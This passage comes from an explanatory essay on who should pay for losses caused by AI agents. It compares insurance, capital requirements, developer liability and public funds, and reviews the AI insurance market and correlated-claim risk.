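| A wealthier company pays what the firm can't | $5,000 for the firm, $495,000 for the other company | Yes, if the other company can insist on it |
| A public fund that replaces liability and charges a flat levy | Nothing | No |

Compulsory insurance makes sure victims get paid, but it prevents harm only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and charge accordingly. With a flat premium, the firm would have even less reason to be careful, because its own $10 million would no longer be at risk. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found evidence of this in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004). American states that made more drivers buy insurance, or limited their liability through no-fault schemes, had more road deaths as a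 result.

A minimum capital requirement keeps the firm's own money at risk, so it doesn't depend on an insurer's judgement. But even $100 million is too little in this example, and requiring $400 million would exclude almost every start-up, including careful ones. Smaller requirements can still remove the worst firms. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post a financial guarantee. Small producers with poor environmental records left the industry, and pollution fell.

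Making a wealthier company liable works best when that company can control the risk, as a developer can by choosing which businesses to supply. A bank that lent the travel company money for an office has much less control. Hilbert suggests following the American Superfund law on polluted sites, so that each contributor would have to prove that it owes less. This would help a server's owner who can't see inside the AI model, but it could also draw in companies that contributed very little to the harm.

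Public funds pay victims fastest because nobody has to prove fault. According to Haykel, the American vaccine fund has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Hilbert notes that about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. Similar settlements would suit AI losses whose cause is too expensive to trace.

Haykel identifies three problems with such a fund for AI agents. First, nobody yet has enough data to set the contributions. Second, if membership is voluntary, the safest developers may leave. For example, if one developer causes $1 million of losses a year and another causes $9 million, an equal levy charges each $5 million. The safer developer would do better outside the fund, and its rival would then have to finance the fund alone. Third, developers may take less care when the fund pays for their mistakes.

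The American fund for oil spills reduces the last problem by paying victims when the polluter can't or won't, and then trying to recover the money from the polluter. An AI fund could work the same way. Haykel would start with a narrow trial, such as one covering unauthorised payments above a minimum amount by financial agents.

The nuclear industry offers another model for the largest losses. The operator of each American reactor must carry about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to roughly $16 billion in total. This gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. But the law limits the industry's liability to about that amount, so victims of a costlier accident would depend on Congress for further compensation.

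### What AI insurance covers in 2026

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, effective January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that would apply to almost any claim connected with AI, for use in policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use the exclusions.

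These exclusions are optional, so a travel company has to check whether its own policy includes them. Even if it doesn't, a general liability policy usually covers injury and physical damage, not a wasted hotel payment. The company would normally need professional liability or specialist AI cover for that.

Specialist policies have narrow conditions. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a start-up, began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It tests a system first, and the policy can pay if the system later performs worse than expected, such as when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy may pay nothing for the booking agent's residual loss, because the agent was expected to fail once in 1,000 bookings and has done no worse than that.

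The cover available is also small compared with a $1 billion loss. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, has offered up to $50 million of cover to businesses whose agents pass its audit. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. A law that required every firm to carry $1 billion of AI insurance might therefore amount to a ban. A more realistic law would require the cover that firms can buy, make the developer liable above that amount, and use an industry pool for disasters.

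Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Suppose an insurer covers 5,000 travel agencies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in any year. If their errors are unrelated, the insurer will almost always receive between 30 and 70 claims a year, costing $3 million to $7 million. If all the agencies use one model and it fails for everyone, there is a 1% chance each year of 5,000 claims, costing $500 million. The average cost is $5 million a year in both cases, but a single $500 million year could bankrupt the insurer. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that caused thousands of losses.

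An insurer can limit this danger by covering businesses that use different models, capping its total payments for any one model's fault, or buying its own insurance. But a cap would leave some agencies without cover when they all needed it. Using AI to test the insured systems may not help much either. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems checking one another can share blind spots.

### Do premiums reward safer systems?

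*Products Liability Insurance, Moral Hazard, and Contributory Negligence* (Higgins, 1980) shows how insurance reduces care and how a policy can restore it. If an insurer pays a share s of each loss and doesn't adjust the premium, the insured party keeps only a fraction 1 − s of the savings from its care. The travel company, for example, will stop running its $0.50 date check if the insurer pays more than 37.5% of each loss.

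Higgins solves this by making cover depend on care. Suppose the insurer charges $0.80 a booking for full cover but pays nothing if the date check wasn't running. With the check, the company pays $1.30 for the check and the premium together. Without it, the company pays the same premium and bears $1.60 of expected losses, or $2.40 in all, so it will run the check.

Somebody has to verify after each loss that the check was running, which costs money. Higgins finds that if verification is expensive enough, companies will compete by promising not to use such conditions, and care will fall again. Automatic logs could make a date check cheap to verify, but verifying that a developer trained its model carefully is much harder.

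Evidence from other industries shows that insurance premiums can substantially reduce accidents. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaks from underground fuel tanks. When Michigan replaced its public clean-up fund with private insurance, whose premiums depended on the condition of the tanks, leaks fell by more than 20%. But in *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that insurers of company directors did very little to monitor the companies they covered.

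AI agents currently look more like the second case. An insurer can inspect a tank and compare it with thousands of similar ones, whereas a developer may replace its model before the insurer has a year of claims to learn from. Insurers can more easily reward precautions they can check, such as spending limits, confirmation screens and logs. A regulator who relies on insurance to improve safety should ask insurers to show that customers with these precautions pay lower premiums and have fewer losses.

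### A checklist for any allocation

Anyone choosing or judging a rule can test it with four questions:

1. **Who pays first?** The injured person should be able to identify the payer and collect without an expensive lawsuit.
2. **Who pays finally?** Follow the money through chargebacks, caps, indemnities and insurance until it stops moving.
3. **Can they pay?** Compare the largest plausible loss with the payer's assets and insurance, after exclusions, and allow for many claims at once.
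4. **Whose care does it weaken?** Look for anyone who could prevent the error but no longer loses anything when it happens.

For the two main examples, with the travel company paying first in both, the answers would be roughly these:

| | $800 hotel room | $100,000 server |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays first? | The travel company | The travel company |
| Who pays finally? | Mostly the travel company, because the developer's cap limits what it can recover | The businesses at fault, by their shares, unless an indemnity moves the developer's share to the travel company |
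| Can they pay? | Yes for one booking, but perhaps not after a faulty update | The travel company may need insurance that covers AI, and the developer pays if it can't |
| Whose care does it weaken? | The consumer's, unless they bear a small charge for errors the screen clearly showed, and the developer's | The developer's, if the indemnity is valid and the travel company can pay |
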